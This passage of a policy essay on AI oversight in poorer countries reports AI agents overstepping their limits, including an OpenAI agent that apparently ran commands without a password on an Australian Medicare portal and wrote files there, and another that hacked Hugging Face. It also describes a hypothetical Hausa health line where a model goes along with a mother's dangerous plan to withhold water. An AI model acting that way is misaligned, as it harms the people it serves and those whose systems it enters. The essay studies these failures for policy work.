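If each of the five steps worked half the time, independently of the others, only 1 failure in 32 would lead to compensation. The first two steps matter most, because an operator that finds its own mistake can fix it without waiting for a complaint.

### A wrong answer in Hausa

Suppose a mother in Niger calls a free phone line that uses AI to answer health questions in Hausa. Her baby has diarrhoea and needs more fluid than usual, because dehydration can kill him. But she has heard that a child with diarrhoea should drink less, so she asks how long to keep water from him. The AI doesn't correct her and tells her to wait until evening.

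This kind of mistake is more likely in Hausa than in English. Developers do most safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, in English and a few other major languages. *LSR* (2026), which presents a safety test for West African languages, cites earlier research in which this training cut harmful answers by about 45 percent in languages with plenty of digital text, but by only 20 percent in languages with little.

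*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal activity when they receive harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In English, such requests produce a recognisable pattern of activity associated with refusing. For most combinations of model and African language, less than 10 percent of that signal remained. The models seemed to represent what the requests meant without connecting that meaning to a refusal. The figure measures internal activity, so it does not mean that the models answered 90 percent of harmful requests.

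Most safety tests check only whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that they miss cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise. The mother did not ask for anything forbidden, so a model could pass a Hausa safety test and still give her this answer.

Adapting a model to local needs can add to the risk. The World Bank warns that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can undo a model's built-in protections. A health organisation that fine-tunes a model to improve its Hausa therefore needs to test the model's safety again.

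### Who would notice?

If the baby becomes badly dehydrated, his mother and the nurse who treats him will probably blame the illness. Diarrhoea is a common cause of death among young children in Niger, so a few more cases would not stand out. The mother may also have little reason to doubt the advice. The World Bank cites a survey of 48,000 people in which 57 percent of those in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones.

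The operator of the phone line could find the mistake with only 25 hours of a nurse's time. Suppose the mistake occurs in 1 percent of answers about diarrhoea. If a Hausa-speaking nurse checks 300 of these answers at random, spending five minutes on each, she has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of finding at least one bad answer. Researchers could judge the AI's advice at Penda Health in Kenya because they paid experts to do this kind of review.

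Few governments in poorer countries are equipped to evaluate AI systems themselves. In a World Bank survey, 80 percent of low- and lower-middle-income governments had either no way of evaluating their AI systems or only basic ones, such as counting users. The survey included only 24 such governments, so the percentage is rough. Counting users would not reveal that an AI phone line had given a wrong answer about diarrhoea, and might even make the line look like a success. The World Bank recommends testing a system with local data before launch and regularly afterwards, because even consecutive versions of the same model can give different answers to the same question.

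Journalists and campaigners sometimes find what officials miss. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised grain because a government AI system confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar errors. Such errors are easier to find than errors on the phone line, because a family that loses its grain knows that something has gone wrong.

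Public databases of AI incidents are unlikely to help detect failures in Niger. They rely heavily on news reports, mostly in English, so a story that appeared only on Hausa radio would probably never reach them. A low number of recorded incidents in a country may reflect only a lack of monitoring.

### Tracing the harm and reporting it

Suppose the nurse suspects the phone line. To check, she needs a recording of the call and the name and version of the model that answered it. The local operator may have the recording, but the company that supplies the model is probably abroad and may have replaced that version.

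The World Bank notes that private suppliers may not have to open their code or data to outsiders, and that a growing number of trade agreements restrict governments' ability to demand source code. But the digital trade rules of Africa's continental free trade area preserve regulators' right to inspect algorithms in the public interest. For the phone line, though, source code would be much less useful than the recording and a chance to ask the same model the same question again.

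A nurse in Niger who notices that an AI system has given wrong medical advice also needs an authority to report it to. Data protection laws have become common, and the World Bank cites counts of 137 countries with such a law in 2021 and 167 in 2025. But wrong medical advice is not a misuse of personal data, so Niger's data protection authority may have no power to act on it. Consumer protection law fits the case better, but only 40 percent of the least developed countries had relevant laws in 2020, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development. Some places lack both kinds of protection, and UNCTAD reports that no small island state in the Pacific has a full data protection law in force.

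A health ministry is the most natural place to complain, but its staff may have no instructions about AI. In the World Bank survey, only 17 percent of low- and lower-middle-income governments had formal guidelines on how officials should use generative AI, compared with 54 percent of richer ones. Another 48 percent of the poorer group were drafting guidelines.

### Forcing a change

Governments in poorer countries have stopped AI products with laws they already had. The World Bank gives three examples:

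- In 2023, Senegal's data protection commission refused to let a company monitor its employees with facial recognition.
- In the same year, Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to create a digital identity.
- In January 2026, the Philippines used its cybercrime law to block Grok, the AI assistant of the American company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual content about others without their consent. The government lifted the ban five days later, after xAI had added safeguards.

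In all three cases the problem was easy to see. An occasional wrong answer from an AI system in Hausa would take far more staff time to prove. Many regulators are also short of money. Among data protection authorities in low-income countries, 43 percent strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Richer countries also have trouble enforcing their rules. A World Bank assessment of 53 economies found that every income group fell short of the minimum needed to enforce data protection rules, and Italy has not been able to collect the €20 million fine it imposed on the American facial recognition company Clearview AI.

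A small country also has less power over a large foreign company. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, Meta said it might withdraw from Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people. Niger has about 28 million and would be easier to leave. Niger's government could block the phone line, but callers would then lose its good advice along with the bad. Similarly, the authorities in Myanmar could block Facebook but could not remove particular posts.

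### Compensation

To win compensation in court, the mother would have to show that the AI's answer, not the illness, caused the harm. The World Bank's *Doing Business* surveys estimated that a commercial dispute took about 655 days to resolve in sub-Saharan Africa, 1,100 in South Asia and 590 in rich countries. The surveys covered firms in large cities, not villagers, and the Bank ended them in 2021 after finding irregularities in some countries' data. Still, the estimates suggest that the slowest courts are not always in the poorest countries. For the mother, the cost of a lawyer and the distance to a court may matter more than the delay.

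A fund that pays victims without a lawsuit would better suit a patient harmed by AI health advice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international programme offered people in 92 low- and middle-income economies compensation for serious vaccine injuries without their having to sue a manufacturer. Companies could finance a similar fund for AI health services with a small charge per conversation. Doctors would still have to decide which injuries the advice had caused, which is harder than it was for vaccines because a clinic has a record of each injection.

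### The largest mismatch between use and oversight

The table compares AI use with two signs of oversight capacity in seven countries. The AI figures are Microsoft's estimates for working-age people in mid-2025. The press freedom ranks come from the 2025 index by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders, which ranks 180 places from 1 (the freest) to 180.

| Country | Income group in 2025 | AI use | Personal data law | Press freedom rank |
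|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | Low | 6%* | Since 2023 | 136 |
| Niger | Low | 9%* | Since 2017 | 83 |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | 9%* | Since 2023 | 122 |
| Cambodia | Lower-middle | 5% | Only a draft in 2025 | 161 |
| India | Lower-middle | 14% | Passed in 2023, phased in from 2025 | 151 |
| Jordan | Lower-middle | 25% | Since 2024 | 147 |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | 16% | Since 2020 | 63 |

\* Regional estimate shared with neighbouring countries.

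Neither sign of oversight follows income closely. Niger had a data protection law years before India did, and ranks well above it for press freedom. But laws and rankings don't reflect the large technology industries, many specialists and markets that no AI company wants to lose in India and Brazil. These advantages can help regulators. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and Meta changed its practices. A typical failure is therefore probably less likely to be corrected in Niger or Somalia than in any of the other five countries, though nobody has measured this directly.

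However, more people appear to be at risk in the lower-middle-income countries. If Microsoft's percentages are right, India has roughly 140 million AI users of working age, Nigeria about 11 million and Niger about 1 million. Even if users in India were several times more likely than users in Niger to get a mistake corrected, India would still have many more people living with uncorrected mistakes.

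The mismatch between AI use and oversight affects the most people in lower-middle-income countries, but an individual user probably faces the worst odds in the poorest countries. Of the seven countries, Cambodia may deserve the most attention. Few people there used AI in 2025, but use was growing quickly, no general data protection law was in force, and the press could do little to expose failures.

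Kenya, also a lower-middle-income country, is in a better position. It had a regulator willing to suspend Worldcoin, and it was the only low- or middle-income country among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and share their methods. Most poorer countries do not take part in such arrangements. According to the World Bank, 118 countries had joined none of seven international AI governance initiatives organised outside the United Nations.

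### Scams and attacks from abroad

Some AI harms reach people who have never used AI. A criminal in another country can use AI to write messages in a victim's language, imitate a relative's voice or look for weaknesses in a bank's computers. The World Bank warns that deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) and mass phishing spread quickly in developing countries because these countries already have security weaknesses.

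Gangs ran such schemes on a large scale before they had good AI tools. In 2016, hackers used false payment orders to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and most of it disappeared through the Philippines. In 2023, the UN's human rights office estimated that criminals were forcing about 100,000 people in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Many of the targets lived in other countries. AI could let each scammer handle more victims in more languages.

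Poor language support has probably protected some people a little from scams, since a clumsy message in Amharic is easy to recognise as a fraud. As models improve in Amharic, they will become more useful to both honest users and scammers, but scammers may benefit first because they do not need a safe model.

The government can question the operator of the phone line in Niger, but a victim of a foreign scam often cannot learn which country it came from. National cybersecurity response teams are meant to help with attacks, and the ITU counted 139 countries with an active team in 2024, which leaves about 55 without one. These teams mostly protect computer networks, so someone who loses her mobile money balance to a scammer using a fake voice is more likely to turn to the police or her phone company.

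These harms weaken the case for worrying mainly about countries where AI use is high. A country with few AI users may still have millions of mobile money accounts, and criminals can use AI to attack those accounts even if the owners have never used it.

### How Australia learned of a breach

Rich countries also struggle to detect AI failures that begin abroad. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into four Australian government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model was researching the cost of public healthcare. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files.

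The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the model had accessed combined health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government found evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the timeline:

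| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the Medicare portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cybersecurity agency |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

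Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI agreed that it should have shared its early findings sooner, but it did not know about the breach for about two-thirds of the 84 days before the email. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government then lost some time too.

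Australia has much of the oversight that poorer countries lack. Businesses and government agencies there reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office, and the government is setting up an institute to test AI and share information about its harms, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. Australia still learned of the breach from OpenAI.

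A developer may not know what its own system has done, either. OpenAI reviewed its records only after one of its agents had broken into the technology company Hugging Face in July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with that investigation said OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after others had contained it. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would have alerted Australia a few weeks sooner at most. Avoiding the other two months of delay would have required closer monitoring by OpenAI of its agents or by Australia of its servers.

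### Letting services start under watch

A low-income country could let the Hausa phone line open without a long approval process, provided that its operator:

- registers with the health ministry and names the model it uses;
- keeps recordings of calls for a fixed period, with the callers' consent;
- pays a qualified Hausa speaker to check a random sample of answers every month;
- reports serious mistakes, and stops the service if the ministry tells it to.

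This would deal with the first four steps of oversight at little cost. Kenya had no such register for its app lenders, and abuses continued for years before the central bank could act. The ministry would need to recheck some of the sample itself, because an operator that depends on donors or customers has a reason to overlook its own mistakes.

Regulatory sandboxes are a more formal version, in which companies test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The World Bank reports that a study of six AI sandboxes, in countries including Brazil, Rwanda and Thailand, found them most useful for teaching regulators about the technology. Sandboxes for financial technology have cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million each. Sandboxes can also take staff away from ordinary supervision, and companies may shape the rules if the regulator is passive. A ministry with only a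 few technical staff would probably do better with a register and monthly checks.

Neither approach covers a general chatbot that people in Niger reach over the internet, because its developer may have no office there and no reason to register.

### Relying on other countries' approvals

Small countries rarely test new medicines from scratch. Their regulators often rely on an assessment by the World Health Organization or by a larger country's regulator, which saves time and scarce expertise. They could do the same for AI medical tools.

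However, approvals of AI carry over between countries less well than approvals of medicines. A malaria tablet contains the same chemicals in Niamey as in Geneva, but a model that gives safe advice in French may give unsafe advice in Hausa. The Nigerian tool that recommended too many laboratory tests was trained on data from patients in high-income countries.

Poorer countries also have few foreign approvals to rely on so far. The European Union has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into other products. Once such approvals exist, a poor country could accept foreign evidence on matters that do not depend on language, such as software security, and spend its own money testing the answers people will hear.

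### Regional regulators

Niger and Nigeria both have millions of Hausa speakers, and Swahili is widely spoken across East Africa, so neighbouring countries could share the cost of tests and reviewers for those languages. A regional regulator would also have more bargaining power, because Meta, which might leave one country over a fine, would lose far more by leaving West Africa.

Governments are slow to hand over such powers. African leaders adopted a treaty for a continental medicines agency in 2019, but the agency got its first director general only in 2025. In April 2025, 49 African countries endorsed a joint declaration on AI, but it is not binding. Shared language tests would be easier to start with than a shared regulator, because governments could use them without giving up any authority. Data protection authorities already cooperate across borders in a similar way, as when Australia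 and Britain jointly investigated Clearview AI.

### Duties on developers

Only developers can see how their general chatbots behave everywhere, so some duties have to fall on them. These could include testing a model in every language they advertise, monitoring what their agents do on other people's computers, and telling an affected government within a few days of discovering a serious incident. Each government would need to name a contact who reads these messages, since even in Australia the warning went to a public inbox.

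Niger cannot enforce these duties on an American or Chinese company, so the developers' home governments would have to. California now requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days, but it does not require them to tell foreign governments. Requiring them to also send the report to the government of any country where people were harmed would add little work, because they would already have prepared it.

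Testing each language adds expense, and a developer might respond by dropping support for a language such as Hausa. The World Bank notes that companies may leave small markets if they have to meet many different local requirements. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring full testing only once a language has a certain number of users, and by letting developers use shared regional tests.

Governments can set their own conditions for the AI systems they buy, without waiting for foreign laws. The World Bank reports that public purchasing amounts to 15 to 22 percent of GDP in many developing countries. A health ministry's contract can state that the ministry owns the call records, that the supplier's system must pass a test in Hausa before launch and after each change of model, and that the ministry can switch to another supplier. The ministry should set the same conditions for free pilots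 and donor-funded projects, because by the time a pilot becomes a paid contract, the supplier may hold so many of the ministry's records that replacing it is no longer practical.
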